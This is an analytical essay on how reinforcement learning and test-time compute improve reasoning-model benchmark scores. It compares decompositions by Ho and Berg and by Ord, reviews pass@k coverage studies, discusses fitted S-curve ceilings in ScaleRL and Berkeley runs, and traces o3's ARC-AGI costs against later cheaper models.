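Ho and Berg measured progress by how much additional pre-training would have had the same effect. For a family of models, they fitted an S-curve relating benchmark scores to pre-training compute. They used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model's score, then divided that by the compute of the presumed base model. The ratio was about 9 for o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and between 1 and 100 for the Claude models, with a central estimate of around 10.

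To divide up the Claude gain, they measured the improvement from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 with extended thinking off, and again with it on at three token budgets. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Because the two gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means roughly a threefold gain from each.

This method counts some of the gain from longer answers as a gain from training, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off. Ho and Berg called their estimates highly uncertain, both for this reason and because they had few data points, some models might have seen the test questions in training, and their calculation left out ordinary progress in pre-training.

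Ord used the same data to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. He plotted accuracy against the number of output tokens and drew a trend line through the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The vertical distance from the older model's result up to that line is the gain from training at an equal number of tokens. The remaining rise along the line to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best result is the gain from longer answers.

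| Benchmark | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The newer model used up to 30 times as many tokens on the MATH problems, and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond. On the mock AIME, the older model scored close to zero, and a straight trend line can't be right in that range. Ord tried S-curves instead and still found that training, with answer length held equal, contributed much less than longer answers. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better base model than he assumed, some of the gain he credits to training came from the base model.

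The two analyses are closer than they appear from their headline figures. On Ord's trend line for MATH, using 30 times more tokens adds 28 points, so doubling or tripling the tokens adds about 6 to 9. Ho and Berg in effect credit those points to training, on top of the 6 it already has, which raises training's share of the gain from 18% to between 34% and 44%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from their choice of measure, because equal gains in percentage points don't correspond to equal multiples of pre-training compute.

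Ord's percentages also depend on the order in which he counts the gains. He starts with training at the older model's length and then lengthens the answers of the trained model. He could instead have lengthened the older model's answers first and added training afterwards. For MATH, if S stands for the score, the two routes are

training first: S(trained, short) − S(base, short) = 6, then S(trained, long) − S(trained, short) = 28

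length first: S(base, long) − S(base, short) = ?, then S(trained, long) − S(base, long) = 34 − ?

His chart has only one point for the older model, at its normal length, so it doesn't show how much that model would have gained from longer answers. The gain may be small. Wu's experiments with length limits included an ordinary Qwen model that did badly on the AIME however long its answers were. If the older Claude model would also have gained nothing from writing 30 times as much, then by the second route all 34 points are due to training.

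Both routes are valid, but they answer different questions. Ord's 82% is the share of the gain that a user would lose by holding the trained model to the older model's answer length, so it is relevant to the cost of running the model. It doesn't measure how much of the gain would have occurred without reinforcement learning. The models also allow only one comparison, between no reasoning training and some. Ord wrote that comparing successive generations of reasoning models would be even more important, but that outsiders lacked the data to do it properly.

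### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

A model's accuracy with one attempt can rise because it learns to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or because it more reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. To distinguish the two, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and compare the share of problems it solves at least once.

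In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning always did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

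Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, made models more likely to find solutions they could already produce, but caused them to lose some rarer ones. Nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that a trained model solved were ones that its untrained version also solved in at least one attempt. The untrained model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that it could have written them itself, although this test used only two problems. Six different RL algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, fine-tuning a model on the reasoning of a stronger one extended the range of problems it could solve.

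A model given so many attempts can reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the AIME, the untrained model had at least one valid chain of thought for five of the six problems they could judge. The pattern was the same in coding, where a program that must pass a set of tests is almost impossible to guess. The study's main limit is that its training runs were small compared with OpenAI's, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would make a model better than its untrained version.

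The Berkeley study by Cheng and colleagues, from October 2026, found a more mixed picture. They drew 1,024 answers to every problem, before and after training the Qwen model on mathematics:

| Benchmark | Correct with one attempt | Correct at least once in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
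| GPQA Diamond | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100% → 97.5% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

Single-attempt accuracy rose on every benchmark, but coverage fell on three and rose on the others. The largest increase was on BoxNet, a planning task about moving boxes to their targets, which the untrained model rarely solved. Adding coding problems to the training raised BoxNet coverage further, to 67%, but lowered CodeContests coverage to 60.5%.

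The AIME figures are much less informative than they look. Cheng and colleagues report that the fall in 2024 and the rise in 2025 come from two problems each, and that three of those four problems depend on one to three correct answers out of 1,024 attempts. Blind guessing would produce about one correct answer in that many attempts. GPQA Diamond has a similar weakness because it is multiple-choice, so a model that varies its guesses enough will eventually pick the right option on every question.

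Individual problems give clearer evidence of change in both directions, including two results that chance can't explain. One CodeContests problem requires summing differences between up to 100,000 numbers. The untrained model solved it in 375 of its 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and code, it failed every time because all its programs were too slow. On a BoxNet problem, a Gemma model went from no successes to 749.

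Cheng and colleagues also sorted the answers to 240 questions by method. Training reduced the average number of distinct methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear among the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. This doesn't prove that the model had learned anything new, because the untrained model might have used those methods if it had been sampled more times. In their theoretical model, reinforcement learning only changes how often a model chooses each method it already has, and this alone can make coverage rise or fall. Coverage can rise when a rare but sound method becomes common enough to show up, and fall when an uncommon method disappears because it seldom helped on the training problems.

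OpenAI's left panel plots accuracy with one attempt, which should rise whether reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable or adds new ones. If it mainly makes existing abilities reliable, the line should level off near the share of problems that the pre-trained model could already solve occasionally, and raising that limit would take better pre-training or examples from a stronger model. A climb like o1's would still be possible under that limit. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model solves 66% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 64 attempts, so training could in principle bring its one-attempt score to the top of OpenAI's panel without adding any ability. If reinforcement learning can also add abilities, the pre-trained model sets no such limit, and a developer has more reason to keep paying for the next tenfold increase in training compute. It would help to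 know how the share of problems solved at least once grows with more attempts, both for o1's checkpoints and for the model it started from, but OpenAI hasn't published those curves.

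## Do open experiments find the same line for reinforcement learning?

Since October 2025, several groups have published details that OpenAI left out of its training chart, including amounts of compute, fitted formulas and the measurements behind them. Their models' accuracy also rises in a nearly straight line over part of the compute range when compute is plotted on a log scale. In the longest runs, the line then flattens towards a ceiling that depends on the model and the training recipe.

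*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by researchers at Meta and several universities, reports the largest of these experiments, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The researchers kept 1,000 of the problems out of training, and the model attempted each of these 16 times after every 100 training steps. The measure is pass@1, as on OpenAI's chart, but the test problems come from the same collection as the training data, while OpenAI's came from an exam.

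### A formula with a ceiling

The researchers fitted this S-curve:

accuracy = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is RL compute in GPU-hours, and R₀ is the accuracy before reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling, the accuracy the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which accuracy is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how sharply accuracy rises around that midpoint. If R₀ is 0 and A is 100%, this is the odds formula again, with B as the odds exponent.

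In a standard run of ScaleRL, the researchers' best recipe, A is 61.0%, B is 1.92 and C_mid is 2,542 GPU-hours. Suppose, for illustration, that the model starts at 41%, so it has 20 points to gain. After 2,542 GPU-hours it has gained 10 of them and stands at 51%. Each doubling of compute multiplies the ratio of gain made to gain remaining by 2^1.92, or 3.8. That ratio is 1 at the midpoint, so at twice the midpoint compute it is 3.8. The model has then made 79% of its gain and stands at 56.8%. If B were 1, it would have made only 67% of its gain by that point.

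Another run let the model write answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. Its ceiling is higher, at 64.5%, and its B is almost the same, at 1.89, but its midpoint comes much later, at 11,272 GPU-hours. With the same assumed start, the two sets of fitted values give these accuracies:

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Answers up to 14,000 tokens | Answers up to 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50.8% | 42.3% |
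| 5,000 | 56.7% | 45.2% |
| 10,000 | 59.7% | 51.4% |
| 20,000 | 60.6% | 58.6% |
| 40,000 | 60.9% | 62.5% |
| 80,000 | 61.0% | 63.9% |

The run with longer answers starts slowly but overtakes the other, as it does on the published charts. It gains 6.2 points when compute doubles from 5,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours, and 7.2 when it doubles again to 20,000. A reader could not tell from those three rows alone that the ceiling was 6 points away.

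### The forecast of the longest run

The researchers tested their formula by predicting the later part of a run from the earlier part. For their longest run, they fitted the curve to measurements up to 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000. Accuracy followed the prediction closely. The fit to the first half put the accuracy ceiling at 64.5%, and a fit to the whole run put it at 65.5%. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within 1.5 points of each other, so the researchers treat differences of up to 2 points as noise.

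The forecast is less impressive than its length suggests, because the curve had visibly bent before the forecast began. By the fitted values, the model had already made 93% of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours, and the second half of the run could add only another 5%. It is much easier to predict how a visible plateau will continue than to predict where one will start while the curve still looks straight. The test does show that training stayed stable and that the estimated ceiling held up, which is useful to know because many long RL runs break down.

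The estimated ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the first half of the same run, starting at 1,500 GPU-hours, gave a ceiling of 100%. When the researchers started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 74%, while the S-curve's was 64.5% both times. They searched for the S-curve's ceiling only between 45% and 80%, but the estimate is well inside that range. They also left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most fits, because accuracy rises rapidly early in training and follows the S-curve only later.

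### Recipes with different ceilings

Epoch AI had argued, in reply to Ord, that a better recipe can make the training line steeper. The ScaleRL experiments show that a recipe can also change the ceiling the line approaches. For example, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe. During RL training, some processors generate the model's attempts while others update the model, and the two groups calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. The added precision reduces this mismatch.

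The researchers also compared ScaleRL with recipes based on those used for four well-known models, including one from DeepSeek, and ScaleRL had the highest ceiling. The DeepSeek-based recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers hit the length limit before finishing. A training curve can therefore stop rising because the run has become unstable, even if the model had more to learn.

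The researchers reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all of the ceilings stayed within the margin of error, so it is hard to attribute a ceiling to any single ingredient. The choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. The arithmetic fix had added 9 points in the earlier recipe, but it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, though it still helped a larger model.

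Increasing scale raised the ceiling more reliably. Raising the batch size from 768 to 2,048 attempts per update lifted the ceiling from 61.0% to 64.5%, although smaller batches performed better early on. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, had a ceiling of 71% and outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute.

Runs with small batches also stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their accuracy on problems held out from the training set was still rising. OpenAI plotted accuracy on an exam, so its curve could in principle flatten earlier than a curve like the ones these researchers fitted to held-out problems.

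### A test that starts before the bend

Cheng and colleagues ran a smaller but in one way harder test on their two Qwen training runs, one on mathematics alone and one with coding problems added. They fitted both a straight line and the S-curve with a ceiling to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice as much compute in total as at step 200.

Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas fit the scores almost equally well. For the mathematics-only run on AIME 2024, the line accounts for 98.2% of the variation in scores and the S-curve for 98.1%. But the fitted line predicts that doubling the compute would add about 4 points, while the fitted S-curve predicts about 1.5. For the run with coding problems, the line predicts 6.6 points and the S-curve again about 1.5.

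The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the line than the mixed run, whose scores bent away from it. The S-curve predicted the mixed run's later scores better in mathematics, on a planning benchmark and on average, while the line overestimated them by a growing margin. The estimate that the mixed run would need 550 times as much training to go from 20% to 80% on the AIME therefore extends a line that the run's scores began to fall below before compute had doubled.

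Scores in mathematics, the main subject of training, followed the fitted curves consistently, but scores in coding and planning were much more erratic. The average over five benchmarks was smoother than some of the individual curves, so a good fit to the average doesn't guarantee a good forecast for any one benchmark.

Cheng and colleagues use the same theoretical model they applied to coverage to explain why both formulas fit so well. Once a language model has learned to carry out its strategies, further training only shifts probability from strategies that fail to strategies that work. If working strategies are rare, few attempts earn a reward and progress is slow. Progress speeds up as working strategies become more common, then slows again when almost every attempt succeeds and little is left to correct.

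The result is an S-shaped rise, and each formula only approximates a short piece of it. Cheng and colleagues proved that the largest possible error shrinks roughly with the square of the piece's length, so halving the length cuts that error to about a quarter. In the cases they plotted, the error is at most a few percentage points when the probability of choosing a working strategy rises by 30 points. Which formula has the smaller error limit depends on where the piece starts and how long it is. The proof covers training on a single problem and assumes that the working strategies are all equally likely, so it explains the general shape but doesn't predict the slope or ceiling of a real run.

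A local approximation also gives unreliable estimates of a ceiling far beyond the data. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the same scores from the mixed run give a fitted ceiling of 48.5% when compute is measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it is measured in training steps. For the mathematics-only run on MATH500, the best fit has a ceiling of 100%, the highest value Cheng and colleagues allowed. They warn that these ceilings describe the shape of the fitted curve and don't establish the highest score a model could reach.

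### Steps, compute and Muse Spark

Fits against training steps and against GPU-hours differ because answers grow longer during training, so later steps take more GPU-hours. Cheng and colleagues fitted both, which allows a rough check of Ord's calculation that growing answers could halve the slope of a training curve. On AIME 2024, the mathematics-only run gains 18 points for every tenfold increase in steps and 13 for every tenfold increase in GPU-hours, which is 28% less. For the mixed run the reduction is 30%. Growing answers therefore flatten the line in these runs, but by less than Ord's assumptions imply.

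The same difference affects another large developer's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's left panel. In April 2026 Meta published charts of reinforcement learning for its model Muse Spark, with compute measured in steps. On the training problems, pass@1 and pass@16 (the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts) both rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meta calls the gains "smooth, predictable" and reports improvement on tasks it had kept out of training.

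If answers grew longer during Muse Spark's training, as they did in the Berkeley runs, the line would be less steep when plotted against compute, though it could still be straight. Scores on training problems are also weaker evidence than scores on new ones, because a model can improve more on problems it has practised than on others. Muse Spark's charts therefore show that a second company saw a log-linear trend over the range it plotted, but they provide little evidence about how steep the trend is on new problems or where it ends.

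### How pre-training affects the line

The experiments so far started from models whose pre-training was already complete. Shen, Li and colleagues varied both pre-training and reinforcement learning in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). They used chess because even small models can learn to play it. They pre-trained models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. The study covers 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters.

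Shen and colleagues fitted straight lines because most of their runs ended too early to reveal a ceiling. At any given amount of RL compute, models with a lower pre-training loss solved more puzzles. This relation became tighter as RL compute increased, with the rank correlation rising from 0.93 to 0.99 in magnitude. More pre-training also made the line steeper, with the slope increasing roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens (a correlation of 0.84). A 1-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on mathematical text showed the same pattern, although this was a single model at different stages of pre-training.

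Only the smallest chess models had runs long enough to fit an S-curve. Among these, models with lower pre-training loss had higher fitted ceilings.

These results make it hard to treat the slope of OpenAI's left panel as a property of reinforcement learning alone. With a weaker base model, the same RL training would probably have produced a lower and flatter line. Shen and colleagues also work out how the slope depends on the stage that a run has reached. For an S-curve with a ceiling, it is

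slope = ln(10) × B × (share of the gain already made) × (points still to gain)

in points per tenfold. The standard ScaleRL run, with its assumed 20-point gain, has a slope of 22 at the midpoint and only 8 once it has made 90% of the gain. Two developers could therefore measure very different slopes with the same recipe, just by looking at different parts of the run.

### Where o1's ceiling might be

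Ord read the ends of OpenAI's left panel as 33% and 66%. Curves that pass through both points can diverge widely beyond them. The table compares three such curves: a straight line, the odds formula with its ceiling of 100%, and an S-curve that starts from 22% and has a ceiling of 77% and a B of 0.60.

| RL compute (left edge = 1) | Straight line | S-curve, ceiling 100% | S-curve, ceiling 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
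| 1 | 33.0% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| 3.2 | 41.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| 10 | 49.5% | 49.4% | 49.5% |
| 32 | 57.8% | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| 100 (right edge) | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 88.4% | 76.2% |

Within the range of compute the panel covers, the three curves never differ by more than about one point, which is less than the likely error in reading the dots. Beyond that range they separate quickly. With a ceiling of 77%, the next tenfold increase in compute would add 8 points and the one after that only 2. A developer deciding whether to pay for those increases would need to know which curve was right, and we can't determine that from the panel.

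The chart from the o3 launch makes such a low ceiling less likely. Ord reads its o1 dots as covering a thousandfold range of compute. If the dots follow a straight line between his readings at the two ends, 26% and about 72%, a curve with a ceiling of 77% would miss them by more than 3 points, while one with a ceiling of 88% would stay within 1.5 points. o3 reached 88%, but it may have had a better base model and more time to think. In the open experiments, larger or better pre-trained models and longer answers both raised the ceiling, so o3's score doesn't show how high o1's score could have risen with more of its own training.

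o1's line is also surprisingly long by the standards of the open runs. An S-curve looks almost straight between 20% and 80% of its total gain. With ScaleRL's B of 1.92, crossing that stretch takes only about four times as much compute. To spread it over a hundredfold range, B has to be about 0.60. The ScaleRL runs on mathematics have values between 1.65 and 2.44, and the GPU-hour fits by Cheng and colleagues to the two AIME papers have values between 0.96 and 1.71. OpenAI may have trained o1 on problems with a much wider range of difficulty, which would stretch the curve in the same way that it does for repeated sampling. Another possibility is that the dots don't all come from one run.

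### One run or many

Dots from a single training run lie on one curve with one ceiling. If a developer plans a separate run for each compute budget and adjusts the settings every time, the dots follow the upper edge of many curves. That edge can keep rising after every run has levelled off, as long as the developer keeps finding settings with higher ceilings.

Shen and colleagues drew an edge of this kind through their chess results. In the best runs with their smallest model, reinforcement learning used 5% of total compute at a low budget and 32% at a high one, so the two points must have come from different runs.

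The two ScaleRL runs with different answer lengths show how much this can change the apparent gain from compute. In the worked example, shorter answers are better at 10,000 GPU-hours, with 59.7% accuracy. At 80,000 GPU-hours, longer answers are better, with 63.9%, so eight times the compute adds 4.2 points. A chart of checkpoints from the longer-answer run alone would show a gain of 12.5 points over the same range, from 51.4% to 63.9%.

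OpenAI's left panel could exaggerate the gain from more compute in the same way if its dots are checkpoints, since a company training its best model would normally choose settings that give the best result at the end of the run. Shorter runs with their own settings might have scored higher than the early dots, and the true gain from a hundred times more compute would then be smaller than the 33 points on the chart.

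## What did climbing the curves cost, and did the cost last?

A developer pays for reinforcement learning (RL) once, during training, and can spread that cost over every question the model later answers, but pays for thinking time on each question. Equal gains from RL and from thinking time on OpenAI's charts can therefore cost a developer very different amounts, depending on how heavily people use the model.

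### Paying once or paying every time

Suppose a developer has spent $1 million on reinforcement learning (RL) and each answer costs one cent in compute (both figures are invented). Suppose also that, as the slopes of OpenAI's two panels suggest, multiplying RL compute by ten improves accuracy as much as multiplying thinking by 3.2. The extra thinking adds 2.2 cents to every answer. The table compares this with the cost of successive tenfold increases in RL.

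| RL budget (invented) | Extra cost, paid once | Answers at which longer thinking costs as much |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | $9 million | 420 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | $90 million | 4.2 billion |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $900 million | 42 billion |

For a developer that expects to give a billion answers, the first tenfold increase in training is cheaper than longer thinking, at $9 million instead of $22 million. The next increase in training costs $90 million for the same gain, so longer thinking becomes the cheaper choice. With ten billion answers, training is cheaper for the first two increases but not for the third. Each further tenfold increase in training takes ten times as many answers to justify its cost.

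The example assumes every answer gets the extra thinking. In practice, users can save it for hard questions, which lowers the cost of thinking and makes training harder to justify.

Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, while their headline results could take 30 times as much inference compute. Developers were already spending more on running their models than on training them. Adding customers doesn't spread out the cost of inference, because each customer asks more questions.

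### o3's scores and their price

OpenAI's September charts had no prices. Those for o3 came in December 2024, when OpenAI had ARC Prize test the model on its ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested two levels of compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results for 100 puzzles that it keeps from the public, from which the tokens per puzzle and per attempt follow:

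| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Tokens per attempt | 56,000 | 56,000 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

The attempts were equally long at both levels, so the expensive setting didn't make o3 think longer in any one of them. It made about 170 times as many attempts, which raised the score by 12 points. The odds of a correct answer went from 3.1 to 7.0, which gives an odds exponent of

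log(7.0 / 3.1) / log(172) ≈ 0.16

That is close to the exponents for majority voting and far below the 0.60 of o1's test-time panel. The most expensive dot on the chart therefore shows what repeated sampling costs at its least efficient, and is a poor guide to the cost of climbing o1's curve.

The dollar figures are also less reliable than the token counts, because ARC Prize calculated them from retail prices and has changed them twice. On launch day, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reported a cost of $6,677 for the low-compute run on 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize counts 111 million tokens for that run, which works out to about $60 per million. At that rate, the high-compute setting cost about $3,400 per puzzle, close to the $3,000 that Ord used.

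In March 2025 ARC Prize recalculated the cost of the same runs using the prices of another OpenAI model, o1-pro. The table still has one figure that appears to date from that change, $66,772 for the run Willison had listed at $6,677. At ten times the original price, the high-compute setting would have cost about $34,000 per puzzle. The current figure of $4,560 per puzzle uses o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which ARC Prize adopted in December 2025.

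At any of these prices, o3 cost far more than a person. ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, and Ord put the cost of an untrained person at $3. o3's high-compute setting used more than a thousand times the compute of the cheapest o1 setting on the chart, so the rise from o1's 32% to o3's 88% came partly from higher spending.

Some of the December result came from preparation for the test. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The o3 that customers received in April 2025 was a different model without that training, and OpenAI didn't offer the same amount of test-time compute with it, so customers couldn't get the December results even by paying the December price. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. At high effort it returned answers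 to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score.

### How Ord's forecast turned out

In his Forethought essay of January 2025, Ord calculated how long it would take for the high-compute result to become affordable. He combined the threefold yearly saving from better algorithms with a 1.4-fold yearly fall in the price of compute, which cuts costs by a factor of about 4 a year. Closing a thousandfold gap would then take

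log(1,000) / log(4) ≈ 5 years

He concluded that OpenAI had given a glimpse of what the same money would buy in 2030. His best guess was that AI systems would score above 88% for what a human costs in less than six years, but he warned that the rates might not hold for inference.

Other models took 14 months to pass o3's score at a small fraction of the cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the puzzles up to February 2026, lists three that had done so. In July, a DeepSeek model passed o3's score for two cents a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

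| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, high compute | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | over 96% | $7.17 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0% | $0.02 |

Opus 4.6 was already cheaper than a person, and DeepSeek's model costs less than a hundredth as much as a person. Ord's limit of six years was technically correct, but the pace he calculated was too slow by a factor of more than four.

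*Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) advertised a roughly 390-fold fall in the cost of matching o3's result. The saving came from using about 800 times fewer tokens, since GPT-5.2 Pro's output tokens cost $168 per million, twice the rate that ARC Prize applies to o3. At that price, its cost of $11.64 per task covers at most about 69,000 tokens, only a little more than o3 used in one of its 1,024 attempts. Vahdati and colleagues likewise attribute most of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel.

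Ord had estimated how quickly the cost of a fixed amount of progress would fall at historical rates. Instead, better models made the extra attempts unnecessary. On a curve as flat as o3's, a modest improvement in the model cuts the cost enormously. High-compute o3 used 172 times more compute to multiply its odds of a correct answer by 2.25, so a new model whose odds are 2.25 times better from the start doesn't need that extra compute.

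Low-compute o3 is a fairer starting point because it made only six attempts. From there, the cost fell by a factor of 1,300 in 19 months, from $26 to $0.02, while the score rose by 13 points. That is still much faster than Ord's factor of 4 a year.

Part of the improvement may be specific to the puzzles. The original puzzles have been public since 2019, and Vahdati and colleagues could not separate better reasoning from exposure to the test or deliberate optimisation for it. Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on the original puzzles but 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format. Costs have dropped on ARC-AGI-2 too. At the end of 2025, a system that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its solutions scored 54% for $30 per puzzle. ARC Prize found that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% for four cents per puzzle.

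High scores on new tests remain expensive at first. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it at a total cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In 2024, ARC Prize's public leaderboard had a cost limit of $10,000.

### Costs at a fixed level of performance

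The puzzles are an extreme case. In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

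Epoch AI gives several reasons for the trend:

- Smaller models can match older, larger ones, often after training on reasoning that a stronger model wrote.
- Developers have found cheaper ways to generate each token.
- Models reach the same answers in fewer tokens. Anthropic, for instance, made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.
- Each generation of processors does more computation for the money.

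Training a small model on a larger one's reasoning also shifts some of the cost of answering questions to training. A developer can pay for the larger model's long reasoning once, use it as training material, and then sell a model that needs less reasoning per question.

Ord studied how the cost of running models rose as they became able to finish longer tasks. Epoch AI objects that he included only models that were the best available when they came out. His comparison therefore tracks the price of the newest abilities and misses the fall in the price of older ones. Suppose a job costs $50,000 with the first AI that can do it. If the price falls tenfold each year, the same job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

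The trend may not last. Models below a certain size may not work well as general-purpose agents, however much they learn from larger ones. Models trained this way also seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so benchmark prices may exaggerate how much cheaper real work has become. Epoch AI still considers a price drop of 5 to 10 times a year very fast.

Falling costs change the meaning of o1's straight line. If costs fall by a factor f each year, the price of reaching a given accuracy after t years is

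price = P × 10^((accuracy − a) / b) / f^t

where P is the original price at the left edge of the chart, a is the accuracy there and b is the slope in points per tenfold. The line moves to the left each year but keeps its slope. For someone with a fixed budget, accuracy rises by b × log₁₀(f) points a year. With o1's slope of 30, that is 21 points if costs fall fivefold and 30 if they fall tenfold, at least in the middle of the range, where the line is a good approximation.

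Progress can stay steady despite exponentially rising costs as long as prices keep falling exponentially. But at any given moment, another 15 points take 3.2 times as much compute. A customer who always wants the best available result has to keep paying for that extra compute, so Ord's warning about costs describes them much better than it describes a customer with a fixed task, who can wait for the price to drop.

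GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100% on AIME 2025 in December 2025, fifteen months after OpenAI published o1's curves for the same competition. More compute can't raise the score on that exam any further. OpenAI tested the model at maximum effort, so the result doesn't show how little compute would be enough for a perfect score.

### Why early reinforcement learning was cheap

The falling price of thinking doesn't tell us how long developers could keep climbing the training curve. At first they could do it for very little. If r is RL compute as a fraction of pre-training compute, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total for both stages by

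(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL compute before the increase, relative to pre-training | Total training compute multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 9.2 |

Ord uses the top row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. If reinforcement learning went from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, OpenAI got the gain with about 9% more training compute. Getting the same gain from longer thinking would have roughly tripled the cost of running the model. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and later tenfold increases multiply it by nearly ten.

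Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made much the same point in a January 2025 essay that Epoch AI quotes. He wrote that every company was still spending little on this stage, that "$1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains", and that companies were working quickly to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. He called this a "crossover point", when a new method was early on its curve and could improve fast. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the $0.1M and $1M figures referred to real models or were only an illustration.

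The best public estimate of an early reinforcement learning budget is for DeepSeek-R1, which had benchmark scores close to o1's. Epoch AI estimates that its reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and cost around $1 million. The model generated about 2 trillion tokens during this training. The reinforcement learning used 20% as much compute as DeepSeek's pre-training, far above the 1% in Ord's illustration, but DeepSeek's pre-training used relatively little compute. It would be 6% of the 10²⁵ operations that Ord gives as typical for pre-training at the time.

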